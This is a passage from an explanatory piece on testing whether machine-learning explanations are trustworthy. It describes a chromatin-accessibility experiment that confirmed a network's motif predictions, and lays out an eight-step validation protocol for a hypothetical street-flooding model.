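The researchers disabled each copy of the motif in living cells. Accessibility fell slightly without the isolated copy, but more than threefold without the copy near other motifs. According to the preprint, *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025), the two mutations were also identical, so neither the motif's sequence nor the mutation could explain the difference.

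This is strong evidence because a network that had learned to recognise motifs, but not how they work together, would have predicted the same loss for both copies. The effects differed slightly in size from the predictions, so the experiment supports the network's ranking of the two copies more than its exact numbers. The experiment also covered only one stretch of DNA. But the researchers found the same cooperation between motifs in all their accessibility models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

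A broader check used data from a separate experiment, which the network had never been given. The motifs the network had identified showed clear signs of bound proteins in those data. A traditional search for sequences that match the standard pattern produced thousands of candidates, but even among its 5,000 best matches, those the network hadn't identified showed almost no specific binding. The binding data could therefore have contradicted the network, as they contradicted the traditional search.

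As in the diabetes research on pancreatic tissue, the researchers used the explanation only to decide where to look. In the *Akr1cl* experiment, even their prediction came from altering the input and rerunning the network, not from reading an attribution plot.

### A protocol for a flood model

Suppose a town has a model that predicts how deep the water in each street will be 12 hours from now. It uses forecast rainfall, soil moisture, the street's elevation, the water level at two river gauges, and the number of readings the gauges sent in the past hour. SHAP ranks river level first, rainfall second and elevation third, which is what the town's engineers expect. They could check the model in eight steps:

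| Step | What the engineers do | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down expectations | Before seeing any more plots, state how depth should change with elevation, rainfall and river level, choose the explanation method and baseline, and decide how many failures to accept | Their own temptation to excuse a bad result |
| 2. Test the explanation method | Run it on a hand-built model that uses only rainfall, and on a copy of the real model with random weights | A method that credits river level whatever the model does |
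| 3. Plant faults | Train 20 deliberately flawed models and count how many meet the expectations | Expectations too vague to fail a bad model |
| 4. Change the inputs | Raise both river gauges together, then raise rainfall in steps up to the heaviest storm on record | Predicted depths that fall in the heaviest rain |
| 5. Check the outputs | Look for negative depths, and compare the total water in the streets with what rain and the river could supply | Floods with no source of water |
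| 6. Break a suspected correlation | Score the model on storms when the gauges sent readings at a fixed rate | Reliance on how often the gauges report |
| 7. Compare models | Train 30 equally accurate models, and some without the number of readings | A response to elevation that is an accident of one training run |
| 8. Use new data | Record predictions for next winter, and for another town, before the storms arrive | Faults that nobody suspected |

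In step 3, the engineers estimate how strongly agreement with their expectations indicates that a model is sound. If 18 of 20 sound models would meet the expectations but 12 of 20 flawed ones would too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the engineers should write stricter expectations before going on. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

Step 6 is included because the gauge operators take more frequent readings when they expect a flood, so the number of readings reveals their forecast. The model's typical error might be 9 centimetres overall but 40 centimetres in six storms when a fault kept the gauges on their normal schedule. The SHAP plot would give little warning of this, because the river was also high in most of the storms that worried the operators, and the model relied partly on river level and partly on the number of readings.

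The engineers could remove the number of readings, retrain the model and start again from step 3. They would need other storms for the final test, because they have now used these six to choose the model. Even a model that passes every step could fail if the town then builds a flood wall, because the data would include no storms with the wall in place.
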